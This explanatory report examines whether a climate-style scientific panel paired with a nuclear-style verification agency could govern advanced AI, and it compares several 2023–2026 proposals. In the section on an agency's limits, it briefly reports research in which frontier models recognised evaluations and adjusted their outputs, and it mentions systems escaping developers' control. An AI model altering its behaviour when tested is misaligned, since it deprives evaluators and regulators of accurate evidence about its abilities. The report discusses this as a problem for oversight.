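# Pairing a Scientific Assessment Panel with a Verification Agency for Advanced AI

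## What do a climate-style panel and a nuclear-style agency do, and what does each lack for AI?

Proposals for international governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from two existing bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists together to tell governments what research has established about the climate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not using it to make weapons. Several proposals would create one body of each kind for AI. A panel here is a body of scientists that assesses the evidence on AI for governments and has no power to inspect or bind anyone. An agency is an international body that sets standards for AI, checks whether states or companies comply, or does both. A paired design keeps the two bodies separate and links their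 tasks.

Pairing the two bodies is attractive because each seems to supply what the other lacks. At the end of 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI is at work but no international body inspects AI development, so nobody has tried the combination yet. Whether it would work depends on how each model operates in its own field and why each would fall short for AI on its own.

### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It currently has 195 member governments, whose representatives meet in plenary session at least once a year. The plenary works by consensus. According to the IPCC, it sets the budget, the work programme, and the scope and outline of each report, and elects the chair and the Bureau, a committee that guides the scientific and technical work.

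Hundreds of scientists write the reports for each assessment as unpaid volunteers. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau of each working group chooses from these nominees and from other experts whose publications it knows. The IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013) ask for author teams that reflect the range of scientific views and the regions of the world, with at least one member, and normally two or more, from developing countries. The three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how societies can adapt, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gases, which is the closest the IPCC comes to setting a technical rule.

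The IPCC assesses existing research and does none of its own. It runs no climate models and takes no measurements (IPCC, 2024). Its authors rate their confidence in each finding using a fixed set of terms, based on how strong the evidence is and how far researchers agree. The sixth assessment report, the latest complete one, cited more than 66,000 sources. For that report, the deadline for a journal to accept a study was one to three months before the authors finished their final draft. Authors can use unpublished material only if they justify its use and reviewers can access it.

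A scoping meeting drafts a report's outline, and the plenary agrees the outline, a schedule and a budget. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft together for at least another eight. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and all must agree on each sentence. Authors sit in the room to make sure that every change is consistent with the underlying chapters. The IPCC (2024) uses this procedure only for the summaries. Governments "accept" the full chapters as a balanced account of the subject, without debating the wording. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly study, explains that delegates fight over the summary because its sentences are used in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations, and the approval session is the last chance to change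 them.

The IPCC aims for its reports to inform policy without prescribing it. It may project what would happen under different scenarios and discuss the implications of a response, but it does not tell policymakers what to do (IPCC, 2024). This separates risk assessment, judging how large a danger is, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. Policymakers make those decisions elsewhere, chiefly in negotiations under the UN's climate convention. The IPCC publishes a full set of assessment reports every five to seven years.

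### The nuclear agency

The IAEA has a founding treaty, a permanent staff and legal rights inside the countries it inspects. Governments signed its Statute in October 1956, and it came into force the next year. Article II gives the IAEA two tasks, which are to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives serves no military purpose. A state gets materials, equipment and training, and in return it lets inspectors in.

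Every member has one vote in a General Conference that meets once a year, but the 35-country Board of Governors holds most of the power. The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's members by region. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers always have seats. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, whereas in the IPCC a few governments can hold up a decision for years. The Board appoints a Director General for four years to head the staff, who may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job.

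The agency's accounting, monitoring and inspection measures are called safeguards. Its Statute applies them to projects that the agency assists and to other activities for which states request them, but does not oblige any state to accept them across its whole nuclear industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains that this wider duty comes from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards.

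Under a comprehensive agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Operators keep records of what comes in, what goes out and what is on site, and inspectors compare those records with the material itself. If a plant's records list a hundred fuel assemblies and the inspectors find ninety-eight, someone has to account for the other two. Inspectors use a numerical limit for each kind of material to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. The Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" that they need for this accounting, and to the people who handle the material. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

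Accounting of this kind can detect a state taking material out of a declared site, but not one building a second site without declaring it, as Iraq did before 1991. The IAEA changed its methods after that programme was discovered. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, the aim now is to verify that a declaration is both correct and complete. To check completeness, inspectors rely heavily on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens their access and that states join by choice. The IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, only if the country has both the protocol and the agreement it supplements in force.

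Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who reports it to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it "shall" report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as automatic in theory. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's rights as a member. The Security Council decides on sanctions. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to the middle of 2022.

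### Frontier AI, training compute and capability evaluation

An AI agency would focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, as it processes enormous amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. Regulators adopted training compute as a measure because they can know it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. They used it to set thresholds, levels above which a rule applies, and by 2024 the usual threshold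 was around 10²⁶ FLOP.

Compute is a proxy for what regulators care about, which is what a system can do. To find that out, they need capability evaluations, which test a system's abilities, especially dangerous ones. Testers might have a model try to break into a computer network, or measure how much it helps a novice with a step in making a biological weapon. Several governments have founded institutes to run such tests, including the UK's AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites that institute's finding that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years of experience.

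### What a panel alone lacks

A panel without a verification agency could not obtain unpublished information and would report slowly. It would also have little settled science to assess, and its findings would not be binding.

Lack of access is a bigger problem in AI than in climate science. Most climate evidence comes from universities and public agencies, which publish it. Companies that build frontier AI hold much of the evidence about it, such as what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved in tests, and how well its weights are protected from theft. Belfield notes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them earlier. Even the UK institute, which has its own testers, depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies can withdraw it at any time, and Rost points out that no rule requires anyone to tell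 Parliament when they refuse. A panel modelled on the IPCC would have even less access. It could ask for confidential briefings, but then its reviewers would be unable to check what it wrote, and governments that were already sceptical would have much less reason to accept an assessment that outsiders cannot check.

The IPCC's current cycle shows how slow reporting can be. The cycle began in July 2023, and the IPCC selected authors for the main reports in August 2025. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables before the plenary in October 2026. Under the fastest, the first report would come out in April 2028, almost five years after the cycle began. Governments disagree over whether all three reports should be ready for the UN's 2028 stocktake of progress under the Paris Agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India,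 Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in calling for the volumes on impacts and mitigation to come later, and the October meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a date. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed session in December agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable to March.

A panel working at the IPCC's pace might have started an assessment when GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and published it after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. That pace is partly a choice. Two rounds of review need only about sixteen weeks, and much of the remaining time goes on getting 195 governments to agree on outlines, budgets and dates. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that AI may need nimbler scientific panels with less institutional and political weight. Such panels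 would avoid much of the delay but have somewhat less authority, since a government finds it harder to disown a summary when its own delegates have agreed every line.

Working faster does not help a panel when the literature it has to summarize is small or divided. Ho and colleagues found a relative lack of research on the risks of advanced AI and deep disagreement among experts, including over whether AI could cause human extinction. By comparison, they note that 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. They also see a political danger. When states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, a mature discipline can resist national interests, but AI risk had no such discipline when they wrote. They suggest modest remedies, including conferences, research agendas, and an early document defining common terms, like the one produced by the UN-backed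 panel on biodiversity. The field has grown since 2023, so part of this objection is now weaker. It still applies to the next generation of models, which governments most want to know about and nobody can test yet.

A climate-style panel is designed to bind no one. Governments tolerate the IPCC's findings partly because they come without orders, and a panel that issued orders would have its science attacked more heavily. Yet an AI panel might conclude with high confidence that some class of model makes biological attacks easier, and no company would have to hold back a release. Climate change does its damage over decades, which leaves time for negotiations to turn a finding into national law, whereas a company can release a model in an afternoon and cannot take back the weights if it publishes them.

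### What an agency alone lacks

A verification agency without a scientific panel would lack an agreed account of the danger, a stable quantity to count, and assured consent from states, and it would have no means of enforcement without political backing.

Nuclear inspectors look for material being diverted from civilian use to a bomb. When the IAEA began work, twelve years after Hiroshima, governments already agreed that the bomb was dangerous. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a common objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that no such consensus exists about AI. The disagreement matters in practice because different dangers call for different inspections. If the worry is that a chatbot will help a terrorist, inspectors should test what released models tell users. If it is theft, they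 should check locks, passwords and staff vetting. If it is a system escaping its developers' control, they need to see training runs and how the company uses models internally before release. Ho and colleagues add that an agency must also decide what to leave alone, since billions of people already use AI every day, and that one year's frontier models are outdated and widely available the next.

The lack of a stable quantity to measure is a deeper problem, because agreement among governments would not solve it. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount does not change. Inspectors can count centrifuges, measure the proportions of isotopes and find traces of enriched uranium on a swab. Rost argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability,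 because the testers asked in the wrong way, because the ability needs extra training to draw out, or because the model recognised the test. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs. Inspectors may also be unable to judge the reasoning of a very capable model, a difficulty that does not arise when they count centrifuges.

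Training compute is the obvious substitute because it can be measured and large amounts of it require large buildings. But the capability that a given amount of compute can produce keeps rising. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms. Because algorithms improve, a threshold fixed in FLOP lets through more capable models each year. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they continue to cover only a handful of the largest systems, which keeps the burden on industry small but does not address dangerous abilities in models below the threshold.

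The nuclear record on consent is better than people tend to assume, but still discouraging for AI. Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 member states in the IAEA. Yet every part of the arrangement depends on states' agreement. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a state can leave the NPT on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in September 2026 the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Iran had given inspectors no access to the affected sites since.

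A nuclear-style agency is harder to set up for AI because it would have to begin with the powers that have the fewest obligations under the nuclear system. The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which exempts the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers. Ho and colleagues expect states to worry that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will carry secrets to their adversaries. The usual answer is to reward membership. Belfield would let only complying countries import the most advanced AI chips, and Ho and colleagues mention bans on importing AI from uncertified countries, much as states refuse flights from places that fail the standards of the UN's civil aviation body. Such incentives should work on countries that buy their chips and models abroad, but they have much less influence on the few countries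 that make them.

The IAEA depends most plainly on others for enforcement, as Iran again shows. The agency began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work there in 2002, and its Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025. The Board voted to refer the matter to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Fifteen months therefore passed between the finding and the report, although the Statute's wording has one follow from the other. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against it (The Express Tribune, 2026), and Russia and China can veto anything the Security Council might do next. Enforcement would be harder for AI, since the United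 States and China each hold a veto and could use it on behalf of their own companies. The agency's lesser penalties, such as cutting off assistance, would not help much either, because no frontier AI developer relies on an international agency for its technology.

### Three criticisms of an "IAEA for AI"

In mid-2023, politicians, academics and company heads took up the idea of an IAEA for AI, and critics soon objected. Belfield groups their objections into three: governments do not agree that frontier AI is dangerous, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA itself has been a failure. Belfield answers all three, some more convincingly than others.

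Belfield answers the charge that there is no agreement by arguing that the main states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will replace speculation with evidence where the science is still unsettled. The claim about states was fair in September 2024, shortly after ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, but later events weakened it. Rost records that the United States and the UK both declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that the United States withdrew from joint testing. Such agreement can return as quickly as it disappeared, so it is a weak foundation for a treaty body that has to last for decades.

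The point about evidence is better, because a model that completes an expert's task in front of witnesses has the ability, whatever a government would prefer to believe. National institutes can run such tests before any international agency exists, so governments don't need the agency to reach the agreement it depends on. However, while a positive result can persuade a doubter, a clean result gives no assurance that the model is safe. Each evaluation also covers only one model, so a panel still has to gather the results and explain what they mean for future models.

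Belfield answers the objection that software is intangible by arguing that training a model takes vast and visible equipment, even if the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks. Extrapolating from 2024 trends, Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4, tens of millions of advanced chips, and five gigawatts of electricity, about what a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also narrow. Each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Hatz's review includes a study of nuclear arms control by Mauricio Baker, which similarly concludes that the difficulties of verifying AI may be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if the effort focuses on chips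 and the technical work starts early.

This holds for the largest training runs but not for the finished model. Critics who treat AI as nothing but code are wrong about those runs. Hatz also reports the reservations of Girish Sastry and colleagues, who themselves favour controlling computing hardware. They note that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel. A stolen model, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied to a thousand places within a day. Belfield adds that the case for these institutions becomes much weaker if scaling fails, or if developers make large gains in algorithms or learn to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have been improving all along, as the falling cost of a given level of performance shows.

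Belfield cites a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, which reports that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. The record supports this on monitoring. Rost rates the IAEA's accountability as strong, because physical inspection produces facts that a state then has to answer, but rates its capacity for correction as strained, because breaches continue for years after they come to light. Iran fits both judgements. The inspectors' account of what Iran had failed to declare was good enough for a Board majority to act on, but it did not get the inspectors back into the bombed sites. It is wrong to call the IAEA a failure, because it does detect cheating, even though it cannot stop it. But the nuclear example doesn't support the expectation that an AI agency could restrain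 an unwilling great power.

The works Hatz reviewed contain two more criticisms that are not among Belfield's three. The first is that AI moves faster than institutions can respond. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency widened them over decades. Belfield takes this as encouragement to start small, but it is encouraging only if AI allows a similar amount of time. The second criticism is that private companies lead in AI, whereas states led in nuclear technology from the start. This one looks easier to answer, because a government can use domestic law to pass an international duty on to companies in its territory. Belfield's plan relies on such national regulation, with the agency checking firms and data centres directly. However, an AI agency could then get only as much access to a company as the company's own government was willing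 to enforce.

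## Who has proposed pairing the two, and in what form?

The best-known proposals with both a panel and an agency date from the summer of 2023, when the idea of an IAEA for AI was new. They list the tasks international governance would have to perform and assign them to institutions. Few were intended as designs for a pair, so they describe each body's tasks in much more detail than how one would use the other's work.

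### Two bodies on a longer list

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, began with eight functions. Four concern science and technology: doing safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving more countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They rated each function yes, maybe or no against four aims, including the safe development and use of AI. For that aim, building consensus, setting standards and helping countries apply them each got a yes. Monitoring compliance got only a maybe, though it got a yes for managing geopolitical risk. They saw the clearest need for monitoring where states might undercut each other, and were less sure that safety alone required it.

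The panel in this scheme is an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. It would assess topics such as how regulation affects innovation, who gains from AI, and which abilities have both civilian and military uses. Ideally, its main decision-making bodies would represent many regions, and its working groups would be made up mostly of scientists. The agency is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which could consist of governments alone or include companies and civil society. It would set standards, help national regulators apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance.

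In the mildest form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stricter Organization would check whether countries had adopted the right regulations and were enforcing them, as the UN's civil aviation body does for air safety. The strictest version would find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues did not choose among these options, but warned that more intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on.

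They had doubts about both bodies. A Commission that tries to represent every country may fail to reach a scientific consensus, because research is limited and its experts face political pressure. Standard-setting is slow, especially when many parties are involved, so the Organization might lag behind the technology. A club of like-minded countries could decide faster but would find it harder to bring in other countries later, and the rules may need to cover every country with a leading developer. Negotiations over verification are difficult in any field and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

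The one combination that Ho and colleagues call obvious is between the Commission and an AI Safety Project, a large research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Project would do research and the Commission would summarise it. They do not set out a procedure for connecting the Commission with the Organization. They do expect governments that agree about the risks to accept standards and monitoring more readily, and they suggest that the Organization might need to work with faster-moving expert bodies. Their only guidance on when to found the Organization is the condition that AI poses global risks that countries' own technical defences cannot handle.

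Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, came closer to a design with separate bodies working side by side. Ian Bremmer runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman then ran the AI developer Inflection AI. They argued that AI poses too many kinds of threat for any single tool to address, and proposed at least three "regimes".

The scientific body, modelled on the IPCC, would regularly evaluate the state of AI, judge the risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions. *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), Eurasia Group's one-page version of the plan, called it the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposed that the UN convene it. A verification regime like those used in arms control would monitor chips and data centres, the most important inputs, to stop dangerous systems from spreading. Eurasia Group listed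 the United States, China and their largest technology companies as the regime's founders.

The remaining body, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would resemble the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system. The Geotechnology Stability Board would try to prevent AI crises and respond to any that occurred. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the Board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

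Bremmer and Suleyman needed the Board because they doubted that chip controls would be enough. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so these controls do little to stop a finished model from spreading. Their doubt is fair, but a takedown order comes late if others have already copied the model. Unusually, their plan would also have developers sign the agreements and help write the rules, with governments keeping a final veto. Including developers answers the objection that private firms lead in AI. Belfield's proposal answers it less directly, by relying on each government to regulate its own firms.

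The membership is harder to reconcile with their reasoning. They wrote that every country's emission cuts add to the total, but that AI is only as safe as its worst-governed country or company. A verification regime founded by two governments and their companies would leave out many of the countries and companies that might be the worst governed. They did want all the major AI players to support every regime, but said little about how to win that support.

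They wanted all three bodies from the start, so creating the verification regime would not depend on a trigger. They wrote only that the panel's reports could inform negotiations, as the IPCC's do, and that the regimes would work together. *Beyond the Paradox*, One World Trust's reply to the essay, called the plan for managing tension between the major powers "somewhat nebulous" and expressed surprise at the lack of an overarching convention. It cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a precedent because that treaty sets out aims, commitments and institutions together. Without a similar convention, the verification regime could ignore the panel without breaching any obligation.

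### A panel now and perhaps an agency later

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose terms of reference included the functions, form and timeline of a possible international agency. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the central proposal of the body's interim report, published that December, was seven functions for a potential institution, including scanning the horizon for risks and supporting cooperation on data, computing capacity and talent.

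The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), distinguishes light functions from harder ones. The light functions are assessing the science, holding policy talks and comparing technical standards. The harder ones, which need more money and authority, are elaborating norms, monitoring and verifying compliance, enforcing the rules, and providing remedies and emergency responses. The report's seven recommendations, which begin with a scientific panel, cover only light functions and do not include an agency.

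The panel would consist of volunteer experts from many disciplines, serving in a personal capacity. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also publish quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks appeared.

Two other recommendations cover how the panel's findings would be used. Governments and other participants would discuss its reports at a policy dialogue twice a year, much as climate negotiators use the IPCC's reports. Representatives of the panel would also join a standards exchange, which would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems and identify where new ones were needed. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support this work. The standards exchange would be more useful to a future verification agency than the dialogue, because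 inspectors cannot check a model's abilities until someone has decided how to measure them.

The Advisory Body's reasons for leaving out an agency were mostly practical. It concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Finally, it saw limits to the nuclear analogy because it did not expect AI weapons to be expensive to build or difficult to hide, as nuclear weapons are.

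It nevertheless sketched what a later agency might do. The agency could set safety standards, verify compliance, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. Possible triggers for founding it included signs of "superintelligence," the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, and the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state.

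These triggers would be hard to use. None comes with a way to measure it, and the Advisory Body left the decision to member states without saying who would declare that a trigger had been met. It acknowledged that because AI systems are so fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. It proposed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue, and suggested that the panel commission research on the question. The panel's findings would thus help member states decide whether to create an agency, rather than guide an existing one. The Advisory Body's precedent for this kind of gradual growth, the control of chemical weapons, developed slowly, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

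### Designs that start from national safety institutes

Belfield would build an agency in stages out of bodies that already existed in 2024, chiefly the national AI safety institutes. The International AI Agency would take over the IAEA's three tasks and adapt them to AI: developing safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and sharing the benefits. Belfield describes five phases:

1. The institutes test a new generation of frontier models, which gives governments evidence of how dangerous the models are.
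2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and begin to test models together.
3. Governments use the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, to agree on risk thresholds and turn them into common standards.
4. Monitoring begins. At first this means checking that companies have published what they promised to publish. Later it could include remote cryptographic checks that do not reveal what a data centre is computing.
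5. Inspectors make trial visits to the largest data centres, for example to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on randomly chosen chips.

Belfield sets no trigger for moving from one phase to the next and expects the whole process to take years or decades. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement.

Belfield would limit chip imports as an incentive, through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. The few countries that make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them are all American allies, so a small group could run the scheme. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because the United States and China are rivals, China objects to the existing export controls, and the allies fear espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members about each other but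 not about China, and Ho and colleagues saw the clearest need for monitoring in rivalries between major powers. Belfield replies that the current controls already shut China out, while the agreement would at least offer it a way back in.

Belfield's design has no panel of its own and takes its evidence from the institutes' tests and the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report informs the summits, and Belfield expected the UN to take over some of the responsibility for this IPCC-style work. Belfield is unusually specific about how tests lead to rules. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for some ability, and each applies it in its own country, Belfield counts the method as a standard. The plan therefore depends on cooperation between the institutes, which the American withdrawal from joint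 testing has weakened.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and uses them to outline a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would give the institutes much more power. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and test every model above it at intervals during development. They could also require a developer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a stated level. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused.

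Accredited private firms could audit each developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used. Governments would track chips, look for hidden data centres and carry out inspections. Scholefield and colleagues say only that it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to do the inspecting, since that could reduce suspicion between states. The agency is therefore optional in their proposal, but they consider American and Chinese membership essential to an effective treaty.

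This arrangement links findings to action more directly than any other proposal, because the bodies that judge the risk also decide that development must stop. But it gives up the separation between risk assessment and risk management that helps protect the IPCC's science from political attack. An institute that can halt a training run costing billions of dollars will face pressure over its methods from the developer and perhaps from its own government.

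Other countries might also be unable to check a national institute's verdict. Scholefield and colleagues note that when tests need deep access and security clearance, an institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's judgement of an American company, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's judgement of a Chinese one. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. They also cite the UK institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, though the treaty would require something close to such certification.

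### Hassabis's changing suggestion

Before the Bletchley summit, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wanted an equivalent of CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the IAEA, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported. He has also suggested a third, UN-like body. CERN carries out experiments, so a scientific body modelled on it would produce new evidence, whereas a panel assesses existing research. That could help with the shortage of research on advanced AI, but someone would still have to turn the results into an account that governments accept.

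He later stressed how hard international agreement would be, citing climate change, and said that rules for AI work only if most nations accept them, according to Axios's *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). At Davos in January 2026, he still spoke of developers collaborating scientifically as they approached human-level AI, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

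In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published a plan for an American-led watchdog, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. It would have industry funding, a staff of technical experts and oversight from the US government. The Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.-Led Global AI Watchdog* (2026) adds that it could test frontier models before release and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reported that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year.

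Hassabis's proposal would have the same organisation test the models and coordinate the response, so it is no longer a paired design. Starting in the United States, which has the strongest developers, would avoid a long wait for a treaty. Hassabis presented the organisation as a starting point for shared international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would listen to an American body.

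### How the findings would reach the agency

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies on a single body rather than two. Other writers prefer many overlapping institutions. The table compares the proposals that have both a scientific function and an agency, or something close to one.

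| Proposal | Scientific body | Standards or verification body | Members | When the second body starts | How findings reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments; perhaps companies and civil society in the Organization | If the risks are global and countries' own defences fall short | Left open |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | Intergovernmental Panel on AI | Arms-control-style regime, plus a Geotechnology Stability Board | All major AI players; the US, China and their largest companies found the verification regime | Alongside the panel | Reports inform negotiations; no procedure |
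| UN AI Advisory Body | International scientific panel | Possible later agency | Independent experts on the panel; UN member states decide on an agency | If systems appear uncontrollable, untraceable or superintelligent | Through a policy dialogue and a standards exchange; no route to an agency |
| Belfield | Safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report | International AI Agency | Probably US allies without China | Gradually, over five phases | Institutes' shared test methods become standards; the report informs summits |
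| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of safety institutes | The same institutes, with an optional international inspectorate | Must include the US and China | With the treaty | The institutes act on their own findings |
| Hassabis (2023 version) | CERN-like research body | IAEA-like body | International | Left open | Left open |

Belfield's proposal and that of Scholefield and colleagues give the most detail on how findings would become rules, and neither uses a separate panel for this. In Belfield's plan, the institutes' testing methods turn into standards, while the report most like the IPCC's only informs governments at the summits. Scholefield and colleagues need no link between panel and agency because they give both jobs to the institutes. The UN Advisory Body describes a route from its panel to a policy dialogue and a register of standards, but not to an agency. Ho and colleagues,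 Bremmer and Suleyman, and Hassabis do not specify how findings would become rules.

A full link between the panel and the agency would specify who must respond to a finding and how soon. If a panel concluded that better algorithms had made a compute threshold too high, none of these plans would require a separate agency to lower the threshold or explain why it would not. The timing is also unsettled. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, but the UN panel's main report would appear once a year. An agency that waited for that report could be enforcing a limit that its own scientists already knew was out of date.

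## How much of such a pair exists at the end of 2026?

The scientific panel exists, but the verification agency does not. The UN panel has published one report and one brief, and the older International AI Safety Report serves a similar purpose under a different sponsor. National institutes test models that companies agree to share, and governments have started or proposed several sets of talks, but no international body can send inspectors to an AI developer.

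### How the UN set up its panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly established the panel on August 26, 2025, by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. They bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the UN one summary report a year that is useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, and they can add thematic briefs when they think one is necessary.

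The resolution gives the panel no right to see a company's documents, test its models or enter its buildings. It also keeps the panel out of military matters. The panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The IAEA's safeguards are meant to stop civilian nuclear material from ending up in weapons. An AI agency with a similar purpose, if paired with this panel, would need scientific advice on a subject the panel has to avoid.

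The panel has no guaranteed future either. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The UN Secretariat supports the panel from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which must be public.

Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 candidates through an open call and recommended them to the General Assembly. UN staff could not apply, and candidates had to declare any conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have two members each, and Russia has one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

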